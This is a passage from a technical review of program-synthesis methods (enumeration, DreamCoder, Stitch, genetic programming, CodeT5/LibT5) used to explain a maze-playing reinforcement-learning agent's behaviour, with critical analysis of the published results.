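A well-known way through a perfect maze is to keep the left hand on the wall. Suppose an agent that does this comes from the west to a junction with passages to the west, north and south. It turns left to face north, then walks forward into a dead end. It comes back, crosses the junction and tries the south passage, which is also a dead end. When it returns to the junction, it is in the same cell, facing north, with the same view as before. It went forward the first time but must now turn left, toward the west, so no program without memory can match both choices.

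A five-step piece will rarely contain both visits to the junction, but a complete run may contain many such conflicts, where the agent acts differently on identical inputs. The agent's memory therefore limits the length of behaviour that a stateless program can reproduce, however fast the search is. The problem is realistic because agents trained in mazes they can only partly see often have a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. The accuracies from 2023 don't show how many failures came from the search and how many were unavoidable for any stateless program. Researchers could find some of the unavoidable ones by looking for these conflicts in the recordings.

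Adding a little memory would enlarge the search only slightly. If programs could also test the agent's last action, the cut-down language would have 115 tests instead of 112, and the number of programs with four `if`s would rise by 11%. A program could then choose correctly at the junction, where an agent that has just turned left should go forward and one that has just walked in should turn. Decisions that depend on something the agent saw 30 steps earlier are harder, because the program needs a place to store what it has seen. The state machines of Inala and colleagues have modes for this purpose, but the maze language has nothing similar.

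### How far the searches got in 2023

In their workshop paper, Eberhardinger and colleagues first gave every method 14 recordings of the agent's full path through the maze, each between 18 and 145 steps long. No method matched any of them. Length alone can't explain this result, since some methods later matched pieces of runs that were well over 18 steps long. They then cut the runs into pieces of five steps, which turned 14 tasks into 229, and lengthened the pieces from one round to the next. They call this progression from short to long tasks a curriculum.

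With the curriculum, a small language model trained on the maze language reached pieces of 30 steps, the best result in the workshop paper. Enumeration and DreamCoder did much worse. DreamCoder was no better than plain enumeration, whether its network trained on 500, 5,000 or 50,000 random programs. Eberhardinger and colleagues concluded that DreamCoder suits their problem less well than the tasks its inventors made by hand, and noted that other researchers had the same experience with it on a set of abstract grid puzzles.

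The random training programs may be part of the problem. In the simplified grammar with equal probabilities, three quarters of all random programs consist of a single action, so they make the agent spin on the spot or walk straight into a wall. A network can learn little from these about an agent that finds its way through a maze. Ellis and colleagues observed that in their drawing tasks, too, random programs were of limited value for training until the system had learned some useful functions.

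The programs that the two searches found in the workshop experiments always tested the cell at (0, 0), a corner of the view, whereas the language model's programs often tested the cell in front of the agent. The researchers say that the searches' programs do not represent the agent's decisions. A likely cause is the way the search breaks ties. With equal probabilities, a test of the corner is as probable as a test of the cell in front, and an enumerator that counts up from 0 tries the corner first. If the corner happens to separate the turns from the other steps in a short piece, the search can collect its five matches and stop before it reaches the cell in front.

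In their conference paper of the same year, Eberhardinger and colleagues found the opposite ranking in the maze. Enumeration and DreamCoder could match pieces almost twice as long as the language models could. The programming language had changed since the workshop version, which still allowed `eq-obj?` to compare two constants. If the three constants and `get` are equally likely, 9 out of 16 comparisons are pointless in this way. Other details also changed, including the length at which the curriculum starts, so this may not fully explain the reversal. But the reversal shows how much small choices in the design of the language affect the length of behaviour a search can match.

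The searches had no such lead in the other two environments. In Asterix all four methods performed about equally well, and in Space Invaders only the language model that also built a library of functions did worse. The games' 10×10 grids give a search more tests to try at every decision. With four kinds of object and four actions, for example, there would be 400 tests of a single cell and about 20 million programs with two `if`s, 30 times as many as in the maze. Finding an enemy in the top row takes ten comparisons, far too many for the searches to reach.

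The sensible reading of the conference paper is that even with a curriculum, the programs reached at most about 50 steps, so a system that had to begin with complete runs, which last up to 1,000 steps in these environments, would have no chance. The paper's wording is confusing and can be read as crediting the 50 steps to a system without a curriculum. That cannot be right, because the results it refers to come from runs with the curriculum, and without one, no method in the workshop paper had matched a single complete run.

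Even 50 steps overstates what the methods could do reliably. The researchers kept increasing the length until they found no more programs, so the last length on the curve means only that at least one piece still had a match. The curriculum moved to the next length as soon as 10% of the pieces had a match.

### Enumeration since 2023

Researchers still use enumerative search, mostly with better guidance or on tasks with short solutions. *Narcissus* guides its search with an approximation of a large language model, built from the model's proposals, and does not query the model itself during the search.

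*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) uses enumeration to discover hidden rules about arrangements of objects from labelled examples. Like the search for the maze, its search lists programs in decreasing order of probability, and it can run with equal or learned probabilities. The researchers chose equal probabilities to keep the comparison with vision-language models fair, because those models had not trained on the same kind of task. The search still had an advantage, because its language contains the concepts from which the researchers built the hidden rules.

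*Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) also searches for a rule that sorts pictures, but it does not require a perfect match. It ranks programs by the share of pictures they classify correctly and uses their probability only to break ties. Under the same ranking, a program that gets 29 of an agent's 30 actions right would count as a good partial explanation, but long programs would be no easier to find. Both picture tasks need only one true-or-false answer per picture, and a rule for that can stay short no matter how many pictures there are, whereas a longer run through a maze usually adds new decisions.

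## Learning reusable functions from short examples

Enumeration fails on long behaviour partly because the search has to build every test from single symbols, even a test already used in many successful programs. After a round of search, a library-learning system looks for fragments that recur in the successful programs and adds them to the language as named functions. The next round can then use each function in a single step.

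### Choosing functions by compression

Many fragments recur, so the system needs a way to choose among them. The usual measure is description length, the number of symbols needed to write all the programs and to define the functions they use. The test for a wall in front of the agent, `(eq-obj? (get grid 2 1) wall-obj)`, has six symbols, so it takes up 120 symbols if it occurs in 20 programs. If the system defines it once as `wall-ahead?`, the definition takes six symbols and each use takes two (the name and `grid`), for a total of 6 + 20 × 2 = 46. If the test occurred only once, defining and using the function would take eight symbols instead of six, so the definition shortens the total only if the test recurs.

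A more general function could take the coordinates and the object as inputs and replace any test of a cell. But each use would need five symbols, only one fewer than writing out the test, so the function would offset the length of its own definition only from the seventh use. Compression favours functions that replace a lot of code and also apply in many places.

DreamCoder measures length through probability. For tasks that a program either solves or fails, Ellis and colleagues choose the library $L$ that minimizes

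$$-\log_2 P(L)+\sum_{x}\min_{\rho}\bigl(-\log_2 P(\rho\mid L)\bigr).$$

The first term is the size of the library. The sum runs over the solved tasks $x$, and for each task the minimum is over the ways $\rho$ of rewriting its solution. The corridor program above has a probability of 1/46,080, so its length is 15.5 bits. Shortening a program in this sense means making it more probable, so the search reaches it earlier.

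### What a function saves the search

Eberhardinger and colleagues (2024) obtained one function that tests for a wall and another that turns left if a condition holds and otherwise goes forward. In the original language, the corridor program takes nine production rules, each of which is one choice in building a program from the grammar. With the two functions it takes three, one for each function and one for the grid.

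Adding the two functions to the simplified grammar from earlier raises the number of ways to produce an action from four to five, and the number of ways to produce a truth value from five to six. The corridor program now has a probability of 1/5 × 1/6 = 1/30, so the search finds it within 30 programs instead of 46,080.

Learned functions shorten the search more when they build on one another. On list problems, DreamCoder first learned a function that filters a list, used it to build one that finds the largest element, and used that to build one that finds the $n$th largest. With this last function, it could write a sorting program with five function calls, which took under ten minutes to find. The same program has 32 calls in the original language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute force would need more than $10^{72}$ years to find it.

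### Shared meaning or shared syntax

Two programs can do similar things without sharing a useful fragment. Suppose one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. Both go through the list in the same way, but one contains `(+ x x)` where the other has `(- x 1)`. DreamCoder can rewrite `(+ x x)` as a doubling function applied to `x`, and `(- x 1)` as a subtracting function applied to `x`. The programs then differ only in which function they apply, and the code they share is `map`, a standard function that applies a given function to every element of a list.

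This rewriting takes a lot of computation because even these two short programs have about $10^{14}$ possible rewritings. DreamCoder stores them compactly by sharing their common parts, but the computation required still rises steeply with the number of rewriting steps.

Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2023), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, avoid most of this work. Their tool, Stitch, leaves the programs unchanged while it builds candidate functions piece by piece. The unfinished function `(eq-direction? ?? ??)`, where each `??` is an empty slot, matches every place where a program compares two directions. Filling a slot cannot increase the number of matches, and at each match a function cannot save more symbols than the matching code contains. If there are ten matches of three symbols each, no way of filling the slots can save more than 30 symbols. If Stitch has already found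 the wall test, which saves 74, it can discard all of these candidates at once. After finding the best function, Stitch rewrites the programs to use it and starts again.

The experiments support the abstract's claim that Stitch is three to four orders of magnitude faster than DreamCoder's library learning and uses two orders of magnitude less memory, although one line in the introduction gives three to four orders for memory too. Stitch took tens of milliseconds per function on a single thread, while DreamCoder had eight processors. A harder test used 250 drawing or building programs per domain, with average lengths of 76 to 189 symbols. Stitch built whole libraries from these programs in 77 seconds or less on average, while DreamCoder did not find a single function in several hours with 256 GB of memory.

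Bowers and colleagues also report that Stitch's libraries usually compress programs at least as well as DreamCoder's. The comparison somewhat favours Stitch because it uses the measure Stitch optimizes, whereas DreamCoder normally tunes its library to the probabilities it has learned. Bowers and colleagues did not test whether Stitch's libraries help a search solve more tasks.

Stitch's speedup over DreamCoder was smaller in the maze. For pieces of three to nine steps, DreamCoder's library learning took 137 minutes in total, and Eberhardinger and colleagues had to limit it to 50 programs so it wouldn't run out of memory. Stitch took under five minutes in their own system. The ratio of about 29 is only a rough guide because the two worked on different programs.

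In exchange for its speed, Stitch misses some functions that take other functions as inputs. A prototype ran one round of DreamCoder's rewriting before Stitch's search and recovered five standard list functions in 51 minutes, compared with more than two and a half days for DreamCoder.

DreamCoder also recognizes only a few kinds of equivalence between programs. It can introduce or undo function calls, but has no rule that `(if (not test) forward left)` does the same as `(if test left forward)`, or that the two inputs of `eq-obj?` can be swapped. Bowers and colleagues point to babble, a tool developed at the same time, which can use such rules if someone supplies them. Babble is 10 to 100 times faster than DreamCoder, which makes it slower than Stitch.

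### Starting with three steps

Library learning needs successful programs to learn from, so the system has to begin with tasks it can already solve, which is another reason for the curriculum. In their conference paper, Eberhardinger and colleagues start with pieces three steps long and run library learning after every round of search. They stop when two rounds in a row fall short of the 10% threshold for moving to longer pieces. In the workshop version, they lengthen the pieces after every round and stop when the library no longer grows.

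The researchers expect short examples to need only short programs, and they expect the functions extracted from those programs to make longer programs feasible to find. The search starts over at each example length, so it carries forward mainly the library of extracted functions.

The evidence for the curriculum is that, in the workshop paper, Eberhardinger and colleagues found no programs for complete runs and so had nothing from which to build a library. This shows that complete runs are too hard to start with, but not that the pieces have to grow gradually, because the researchers did not try starting with pieces of, say, 15 steps. Using short pieces also provided many more tasks from which to build the library.

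With a 10% threshold, the system can move on while 90% of the pieces are still unmatched, so the functions it learns may come mostly from the easiest tenth of the agent's behaviour.

### What the systems learned

The conference paper compares the libraries of DreamCoder and LibT5, a small language model combined with DreamCoder's library learning:

| Environment | DreamCoder | LibT5 |
|---|---|---|
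| Maze | 17 functions | 27 functions |
| Asterix | 4 | 8 |
| Space Invaders | 15 | 23 |

DreamCoder's maze library has several layers. One function, `f10`, uses seven that the system had discovered earlier. LibT5's maze library is larger but flatter, with more functions that do nearly the same thing. In Space Invaders, where LibT5 did worst, its library was both larger and deeper than DreamCoder's. Ellis and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.79 between library depth and solved tasks, but this did not hold here.

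Functions make programs shorter, but not always easier to read. One DreamCoder program matches 24 steps in the maze with only ten symbols after its list of inputs. The most important symbol, `f5`, stands for six functions nested inside one another. Description length counts each definition once for the whole collection of programs, but someone who wants to understand this program has to read all six definitions.

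### What a library reveals about the agent

Eberhardinger and colleagues propose that people can inspect a library to infer which concepts the agent has learned. This would make library learning valuable even if the programs covered only short stretches of behaviour. However, the libraries printed in the workshop paper give good reasons to doubt the proposal.

The three libraries have little in common, even though they all come from recordings of the same agent. Enumeration produced three functions, DreamCoder seven and LibT5 114. The libraries differ in the same way as the programs they came from. The functions from enumeration and DreamCoder check only the corner cell, while LibT5's mostly check the cell in front. If the libraries contained the agent's concepts, different search methods should find the same ones.

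Some functions also contain words that have no effect on what they do. Written out in full, LibT5's function `f108` is

```
(lambda (grid)
  (if (eq-obj? (get grid 2 1)
               (if (eq-obj? (get grid 2 1) empty)
                   goal
                   wall))
      left
      forward))
```

This function is the corridor program again, although it appears to check for the goal. It compares the cell in front with `goal` only when that cell is empty, so the comparison is always false and the agent goes forward. If the cell is not empty, the function compares it with `wall` and turns left if they match. One of DreamCoder's seven functions contains `not` twice in a row, which also has no effect.

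Eberhardinger and colleagues point out three LibT5 functions that behave identically, but more than 25 of the printed definitions amount to "turn left at a wall, otherwise go forward". They differ in the order of the inputs, whether they use `not`, or which other functions they call. Counting all 114 functions as separate concepts would therefore badly overestimate what the agent has learned.

None of the functions in these libraries contains `right`. In the one recording that the paper prints in full, the agent turns left three times, which is equivalent to turning right once, and then walks forward. The agent may never use `right`, and since three different methods produced libraries without it, its absence is more likely due to the agent than to any one method. But counting the actions in the recordings would settle this without a library.

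Agreement about what the agent looks at is harder to interpret. The 2024 study, which used a different search and Stitch, also produced a function that checks for a wall at (2, 1). This is some evidence that the cell matters, but almost any program that gets through a maze without walking into walls will check the cell in front, whatever the network does internally. The function may therefore reflect the structure of the maze more than the agent's behavior.

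Work outside reinforcement learning gives the proposal some support. Kumar and colleagues also asked people to describe the 4×4 patterns for which DreamCoder wrote programs. When DreamCoder could learn a library, boards with shorter human descriptions tended to have shorter programs, but without a library the two lengths were not significantly correlated. This suggests that the learned functions overlap with concepts people use. However, the comparison involved only lengths, and the boards came from an experiment designed to bring out patterns people expect. For a trained agent, a library can capture real regularities in the recorded behaviour, but the network may produce that behaviour in some other way.

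### When a library hurts

A library makes programs shorter but, as Ellis and colleagues note, it also gives the search more options at each choice. In the simplified grammar, the two new functions make the corridor program about 1,500 times more probable, but they make every program that doesn't use them less probable. For example, the probability of a program that turns right if the goal is at (0, 0) and otherwise goes forward falls from 1/46,080 to 1/108,000, so the search may take more than twice as long to find it.

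Adding several functions that do the same thing to a library enlarges the search without making any new behaviour possible. If 25 functions do the same thing, a program that uses such a function twice has 625 versions with identical behaviour, and an enumerator may test all of them. Both Stitch and DreamCoder's module can add such duplicates because neither checks whether two functions always return the same result.

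The curriculum adds another risk: a test of an irrelevant cell that matches short pieces by accident could recur in several successful programs and enter the library. The search can then add this test in one step, so it will try it early on longer pieces, where it no longer works. Eberhardinger and colleagues suspected something like this in 2024, when a library helped their evolutionary search on short pieces but hurt it on pieces longer than 80 steps.

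In the conference paper, the language model ran both with and without a library, which allows a direct comparison. The library improved results in the maze but worsened them in Asterix and Space Invaders. In Space Invaders, the model used library functions even for tasks that the original primitives could solve more simply, and its programs became too complicated. The researchers suggest giving complex functions a lower probability or removing functions that are no longer useful, but tested neither. The number of functions alone does not predict the harm. LibT5 outperformed every other method in the workshop paper with 114 functions, while the library that worsened results in Asterix had only eight.

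### Libraries built with language models

Later systems brought large language models into library learning. In LILO, from 2023, a language model proposes programs alongside a conventional search (*A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, 2025). Stitch then compresses the programs into reusable functions, which LILO documents automatically, according to *VeriBase* (2026). ReGAL, another early system of this kind, groups related pieces of code and has a language model rewrite them around shared functions.

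*Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) criticizes this line of work for staying mostly in small, constrained domains, and proposes a benchmark in which a system must combine several code repositories into one library. *VeriBase* extends the idea to software verification, where a library also needs reusable theorems about what its functions do. Such theorems could in principle help remove LibT5's duplicate functions, since a proof that two functions always return the same action would justify deleting one.

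Compression is no longer essential either. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026), GPT-5.2 wrote Python programs that reproduce patterns, and it could define helper functions and reuse them later. It had no explicit goal of making the programs shorter, so its choice of helpers depended on what it had learned about good code from its training data. Such code may be easier to read than `f5`, but using it to explain an agent brings back the problem of the ready-made "fruit to the east" condition in a new form. A function that a language model has named `avoid_dead_end` sounds like a discovery about the agent, even if it only checks one cell for a wall.

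## Evolving programs instead of enumerating them

Genetic programming keeps a population of programs, selects the better ones and alters them at random to produce the next population. Eberhardinger and colleagues applied it to the maze agent in 2024, using nearly the same language as before and again progressing from short to long pieces of behaviour.

This progression makes a population useful, because any program that matches ten steps also matches the first nine. Enumeration doesn't use this, because it starts over at each length. When the pieces grow from nine steps to ten, evolution starts with the last population from length nine. Some of those programs already match nine steps, and a small change, such as a different coordinate or one more `if`, may be enough to match ten.

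### From one generation to the next

The method treats each program as a tree. This program, an example from the 2024 study, turns left if the goal is at (1, 0) and otherwise goes forward:

```
if
├── eq-obj?
│   ├── get
│   │   ├── x
│   │   ├── 1
│   │   └── 0
│   └── goal
├── left
└── forward
```

The first population consists of 1,000 random programs, each at most six levels deep. To make one, the system picks a random rule that returns an action. It then picks a random rule of the right type for each input the first rule needs, and continues until every branch ends in a symbol that needs no inputs.

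To mutate a program, the system picks random nodes and replaces the rule at each one with a new rule of the same type. If the new rule takes the same types of input as the old one, the branches below it stay in place. Otherwise, the system grows new ones. Changing `1` to `2`, `0` to `1` and `goal` to `wall` turns the tree above into the corridor program.

Crossover swaps branches between two programs. It picks a node in one, looks for a node of the same type in the other, and exchanges the two along with everything below them. The `forward` in the tree can change places with a complete `if` from another program, because both return an action, and the result is a program with two `if`s. The cut-down maze language has nearly 700 times as many programs with two `if`s as with one. Crossover can turn a program with one `if` into a program with two in a single step, if the population contains the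 right parts.

The changes are often large. Mutation picks each node with probability 1/2, so on average it picks four or five of the nine nodes in the tree above. If it picks the root, three of the four action rules in the simplified grammar replace the whole program with a single action.

The system chooses the parents of the next generation by tournament selection, which means drawing 100 programs at random and taking the fittest. In a population of 1,000, the winner is in the top 5% more than 99% of the time, so a mediocre program has almost no chance of becoming a parent.

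### Matches against length

The fitness of a program $\rho$ is

$$\text{Fitness}(\rho)=\frac{1}{1+N-M+w\cdot\text{size}(\rho)},$$

where $N$ is the number of sub-trajectories, $M$ is the number that the program matches from start to finish, and size is the number of symbols in the program. Eberhardinger and colleagues set the weight $w$ to 0.025. A program of 12 symbols that matches 40 out of 100 sub-trajectories has a fitness of

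$$\frac{1}{1+100-40+0.025\cdot 12}=\frac{1}{61.3}\approx 0.016.$$

A tournament depends only on which program has the highest fitness, so the exact value hardly matters. Ranking programs by fitness is the same as ranking them by $M-0.025\cdot\text{size}$, so 40 extra symbols offset one extra match. A program of 52 symbols with 41 matches also has a fitness of 1/61.3.

Without the size penalty, a program could accumulate useless code, such as an `if` with the same action in both branches, without losing fitness. Researchers call this growth bloat. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) points out that bloated programs are harder to read and edit, which undermines a main reason for using programs. With the penalty, the shorter of two programs with the same number of matches always ranks higher.

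The penalty also discourages lookup tables. Identifying one view of the maze takes 25 cell tests, or 176 symbols including the `and`s, the `if` and the action. The penalty for these symbols cancels out 4.4 matches, so memorizing a view raises the score only if it lets the program match at least five more pieces. But 40 symbols per match still allows programs that are long for a reader, and a library function counts as one symbol however much code it contains.

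If no program in the population matches any piece, only the penalty distinguishes them, and selection pushes the population toward programs that consist of a single action. Evolution therefore needs early successes as much as library learning does. A program also gets no credit for matching part of a piece, so one that gets nine out of ten actions right in every piece has $M=0$.

### Speed in the maze

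Eberhardinger and colleagues timed each method as it worked through pieces of three to nine steps, until it was ready to start on length ten. They report the times for each phase, which add up as follows, in minutes:

| Method | Searching or generating programs | Training a network | Library learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic programming | 8.9 | none | 4.7 | 13.67 |
| Enumeration | 70.9 | none | 137.0 | 208.00 |
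| DreamCoder | 70.9 | 87.1 | 137.0 | 295.08 |
| CodeT5 (language model) | 73.4 | 427.3 | none | 500.66 |
| LibT5 (CodeT5 with a library) | 73.4 | 427.3 | 32.9 | 533.52 |

By these totals, evolution was 15 times as fast as enumeration and 39 times as fast as LibT5. It also needed less hardware than the language models. Genetic programming, enumeration and DreamCoder ran on four processor cores of the same type, whereas the language models ran on four cores of another type plus a graphics card.

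Part of evolution's speed advantage over enumeration comes from its faster library-learning tool, Stitch. Enumeration used DreamCoder's slower library learning, which took up two thirds of its time. If library learning had taken the same time as it did for evolution, enumeration would have needed about 76 minutes, 5.5 times as long as evolution. The researchers also didn't time enumeration separately, but used DreamCoder's times without the training of its network.

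The budgets also differed. Enumeration and DreamCoder used their full 720 seconds at each length from five on. The language models could write 100 programs per task. Evolution could stop as soon as it matched 10% of the pieces. Eberhardinger and colleagues estimate a worst case of 136.7 minutes, if evolution ran all ten generations at every length. That is exactly ten times the measured total, so the timed runs apparently needed only one generation per length. Outside the timing test, the method moves on only after ten generations or once it matches 95% of the pieces. Ten generations of search at each length would take about 89 minutes, more than the 71 minutes of DreamCoder's search. The speed advantage is therefore well supported for reaching a low threshold, but not for a full run.

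The small codebase is a practical advantage regardless of the stopping rule. The whole implementation has 1,247 lines of Python, about 2% as much code as DreamCoder, though DreamCoder is also a more general system.

### Longer pieces, lower accuracy on short ones

Evolution matched fewer pieces of up to 35 steps than enumeration and DreamCoder did, but more than the language models did. It did better than all of them on longer pieces, and it could match pieces about twice as long as DreamCoder could.

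The weakness on short pieces may come from the difference between fitness and accuracy. Accuracy is high when each piece has a matching program, even if every piece needs a different one. Fitness measures how many pieces a single program matches. A program that matches only one unusual piece out of 100 has a fitness of about 0.01, so it will almost certainly lose tournaments to a program that matches 40, even if no other program matches that piece. Enumeration has no such competition and can keep a separate program for every piece. Evolution's bias toward programs that cover many pieces is arguably an advantage for explanation, but accuracy does not measure it.

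Eberhardinger and colleagues consider the lower accuracy on short pieces unimportant because they want a program for the whole policy. They add, rightly, that short pieces are easier to match by accident. But discounting short pieces makes the result depend on the longest ones, where the comparison is least reliable. The curve for evolution is an average over ten runs with different random seeds, and the researchers mention no repeated runs for the other methods. An average of ten runs stays above zero as long as one run still finds a match, which helps evolution's curve extend to longer pieces.

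All of these results come from an agent in one kind of maze. The 2023 maze ranking did not hold in Asterix or Space Invaders, and the 2024 ranking may not hold outside mazes either.

### Libraries can trap the population

Eberhardinger and colleagues also ran evolution without a library. Evolution with a library was almost 10% more accurate on the shortest pieces and usually more accurate on lengths from 10 to 80, but less accurate on anything longer. They had restricted the library to short functions and limited how many the system could add. When they removed the limit on how many, evolution with a library did not reach pieces of 45 steps.

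They suspect that the functions lead the population into local maxima, where every small change makes a program worse although a much better program exists elsewhere. A function can give a program many matches at once, and the strong selection then fills the population with that program's descendants. If the function checks a cell that is irrelevant on longer pieces, removing it may lose most of those matches before the program gains any new ones.

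Earlier work on evolved policies suggests some ways around this. In *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017) evolved control equations using tournaments among only three programs, in which the winner comes from the top 5% about 14% of the time. They also filled 30% of each new population with fresh random programs, because smaller populations with fewer fresh programs often settled on poor solutions.

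In *Découverte de Politiques Interprétables pour l'Apprentissage par Renforcement via la Programmation Génétique*, Videau (2021) used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts programs by behaviour and lets each compete only with those that behave similarly. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ordinary evolution produced programs that stood still and scored 999. MAP-Elites found one that moved and scored 2,152, while a neural network scored 2,605. In the maze, a similar scheme could protect programs that match unusual pieces.

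### Evolving for reward is easier than imitating

Hein and colleagues aimed their method at industrial systems such as gas turbines, where engineers are more likely to accept a controller they can understand. They first trained a neural network on recorded data to predict how a system responds to actions, then evolved equations that earned a high reward in this simulated system. They kept the best equation at each level of complexity, rather than adding a size penalty to the fitness, so that an engineer can choose how much performance to give up for a simpler formula. Their complexity measure counts a variable as 1, a division as 2 and an `if` as 5, and engineers can change these weights to match what they find readable.

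Some very short equations worked. In mountain car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, pushing in the direction the car was already moving was enough. Ten separate runs on cart-pole mostly produced equations with the same variables and the same ratios between coefficients.

Hein and colleagues also evolved equations to copy the actions of a trained network, which is closer to what the maze study does. When these equations controlled the real systems, they did about as well on mountain car as the equations evolved for reward. They did worse and varied more on cart-pole, and they failed completely on a benchmark that is modelled on industrial plants and has three continuous actions and a partly hidden state.

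Videau also found that imitating a network worked poorly, even after he added DAgger. The programs grew into unreadable formulas without performing much better. He suspects that the network's outputs are too irregular, with small quirks that a program cannot easily reproduce. A program evolved for reward can ignore these quirks, but an explanation of the network has to account for any that affect its actions. The maze agent is easier to imitate because it has only three actions. In the 2024 study, the programs also never controlled the agent, which is the test that exposed the failures in both earlier studies.

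Because Videau's policy for landing a simulated spacecraft is a readable program, he could find a flaw in it by reading the formulas. The program fires the main engine according to height and vertical speed, and the side engines according to tilt, sideways position and sideways speed. The main engine's formula does not include the craft's orientation, so an upside-down craft would accelerate into the ground. Simulations confirmed this.

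### Work since 2024

Eberhardinger and colleagues suggest training a network to guide mutations, and *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) has since used language models to evolve programs in a similar grid language. *Naturally Interpretable Control Policies via Graph-based Genetic Programming* (Nadizar, Medvet and Wilson, 2024) changes the form of the programs, evolving graphs instead of trees for tasks with continuous actions. In a graph, several parts of a program can use the same intermediate result without repeating the code for it.

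*Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (Wang, Bulitko and colleagues, 2026) replaces evolution with a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The transformer reads a set of observations and actions from a simulated grazing animal, which is controlled by a network with 300 weights, and writes a formula to explain its behaviour, such as "move toward the neighbouring cell with the most grass". The researchers trained the transformer on random formulas and their outputs, after removing formulas that almost always give the same action. They report that it was more accurate on average than a genetic algorithm and much faster. They measure accuracy as the share of individual actions on which the formula and the animal agree, so a formula can score well without matching every action.

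The transformer is faster only once it has been trained, and training it is worthwhile if a fixed language serves many agents. In the maze, the language changed whenever the library grew, and LibT5 had to be retrained at every length, which took 427 of its 534 minutes.

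## A small language model trained on the custom language

LibT5 is slow to retrain because it relies on training a language model to write the programs. In 2023, Eberhardinger and colleagues trained CodeT5, a small language model for code, to read a recording of the agent and write a program that matches it. They tested the model both alone and with a library, as LibT5. A well-trained model could write a suitable program directly instead of working through a list of candidates.

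CodeT5 dates from 2021 and turns one text into another. Its makers had pre-trained it on eight programming languages, which *A Syntax-Guided Multi-Task Learning Approach for Turducken-Style Code Generation* (2023) lists as Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby, C and C#. None of these is a form of Lisp, and as Eberhardinger and colleagues pointed out in 2024, nobody had put programs in their custom language online. They therefore had to make the training examples themselves. (Later systems avoid this problem by having large models write Python.)

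### From random programs to training examples

The researchers drew 50,000 random programs from the grammar and ran each one once in a randomly chosen environment. In the conference paper, a run lasted 5 to 60 steps in the maze and 3 to 20 in the MinAtar games. In the games, the trained agent first played for a random time so that the programs started from more varied positions. Each run produced a recording, which was paired with its program. CodeT5 went through all 50,000 pairs five times, learning to recover the program from the recording.

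The researchers then gave the trained model recordings of the real agent. It wrote 100 programs for each sub-trajectory in the maze and 500 for each in the games, and a filter kept the valid programs that passed the matching test. LibT5 also extracted functions from these programs. The researchers drew 50,000 new random programs from the enlarged language and trained the model again.

The model takes in text, so the researchers wrote each grid as a string of digits followed by the action. This is the five-step example that Eberhardinger and colleagues print, with a line for each step:

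```
22222222221222212222122220 left
12222222221222222222222223 left
11121121221211122222222222 left
22222222221111122122111211 forward
22222222221111121222112111 forward
```

A 1 is an empty cell and a 2 is a wall. The first 25 digits are the rows of the 5×5 view, one after another. The last digit is evidently the agent's direction, since it goes from 0 to 3, 2 and 1 as the agent turns left three times. In the fourth step, the view is

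```
2 2 2 2 2
2 2 2 2 2
1 1 1 1 1
2 2 1 2 2
1 1 1 2 1
```

The agent stands at the left end of the middle row and faces right, along an open corridor. The cell in front of it is a wall in the first three steps and empty in the last two, so the corridor program matches all five actions. The program `(if (eq-direction? y direction-1) forward left)` also matches all five, although it checks only the direction. It has six symbols and the corridor program has nine, and this recording gives no reason to prefer either one.

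Longer recordings settle more of these questions but make the prompts longer. According to *Dr. Boot* (2025), CodeT5 was pre-trained on inputs of at most 512 tokens, the chunks into which a language model divides text. Sixty steps in the maze contain 1,560 digits, and 20 steps on a 10×10 grid contain 2,000. Either recording would fit into 512 tokens only if each token held three or four digits, even before counting the actions. The researchers capped the length of their prompts and named the cap as an obstacle to larger grids. They suggested replacing the text with an image encoder.

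The model also gets few attempts. At the rate assumed earlier for enumeration, a search can test about 3.3 million programs in 720 seconds, while the model writes 100. If each program it writes has an independent chance $p$ of matching, the chance that at least one of $n$ programs matches is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each program the model writes has an independent probability $p$ of matching, the chance that at least one of $n=100$ programs matches is about 63% for $p=1\%$ and 10% for $p=0.1\%$. The model can compete with the enumerator only if its programs are tens of thousands of times more likely to match than the average program in the enumerator's list.

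### What random programs teach

As with DreamCoder, training on random programs is probably a weakness here, because a model learns little about an agent heading for the exit from programs that make the agent spin on the spot.

Eberhardinger and colleagues also did not remove programs with conditions that are always true. A program that goes forward if a wall is a wall and otherwise turns left produces the same recordings as `forward`, but the model has to learn to output the longer program. Even a sensible condition may never change its value during a short run. If a program turns right at the goal but never comes near it, the recording contains no evidence of that rule, so the model can only guess it. DreamCoder's training reduces this problem by using the most probable program for each behaviour, along with solutions to real tasks. LibT5 trains only on random programs, even after it has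 found programs that match the real agent.

Earlier work had shown that such training can carry over poorly to different data. Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019) studied a network that writes programs for the robot Karel, including loops and conditions, from examples of the grid before and after a run (*Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*). On the standard test set, 73.5% of its programs were correct. This share fell to 27.9% when the researchers kept the test programs but drew the grids from a more varied distribution. For programs with one loop inside another, which were rare in the training data, the share was 0.64%.

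The network was right on only 16% of programs with a single action, but on 73% of those with eight. Every program in its training data had at least two actions, so single-action programs were unfamiliar. LibT5 always has a similar mismatch, because it is trained on recordings of random programs but used to explain recordings of a trained agent.

Shin and colleagues showed that better training data helps. They drew new grids for the training programs, spread evenly over features such as the number of walls, and kept a set of grids only if together they made the program use every branch. A network trained on this data gained 42 to 69 percentage points on selected difficult test sets. In their conference paper, Eberhardinger and colleagues suggest recording several runs of each program, which would cover more of its branches.

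### How many programs are enough

In 2024, Eberhardinger and colleagues called 50,000 random programs "far from sufficient" for learning what the language means. Their evidence comes from Jin and Rinard (2023), who used one million programs, also for Karel, in *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs*. These programs had no loops or conditions, only sequences of one to eight operations (move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up), with an average length of 2.5. The model had 350 million parameters and no pre-training. For each training program, it received five 8×8 grids as they were before and after the program ran. In each of 5,000 tests, it wrote one program for a new set of grids, and 96.4% of these programs were correct.

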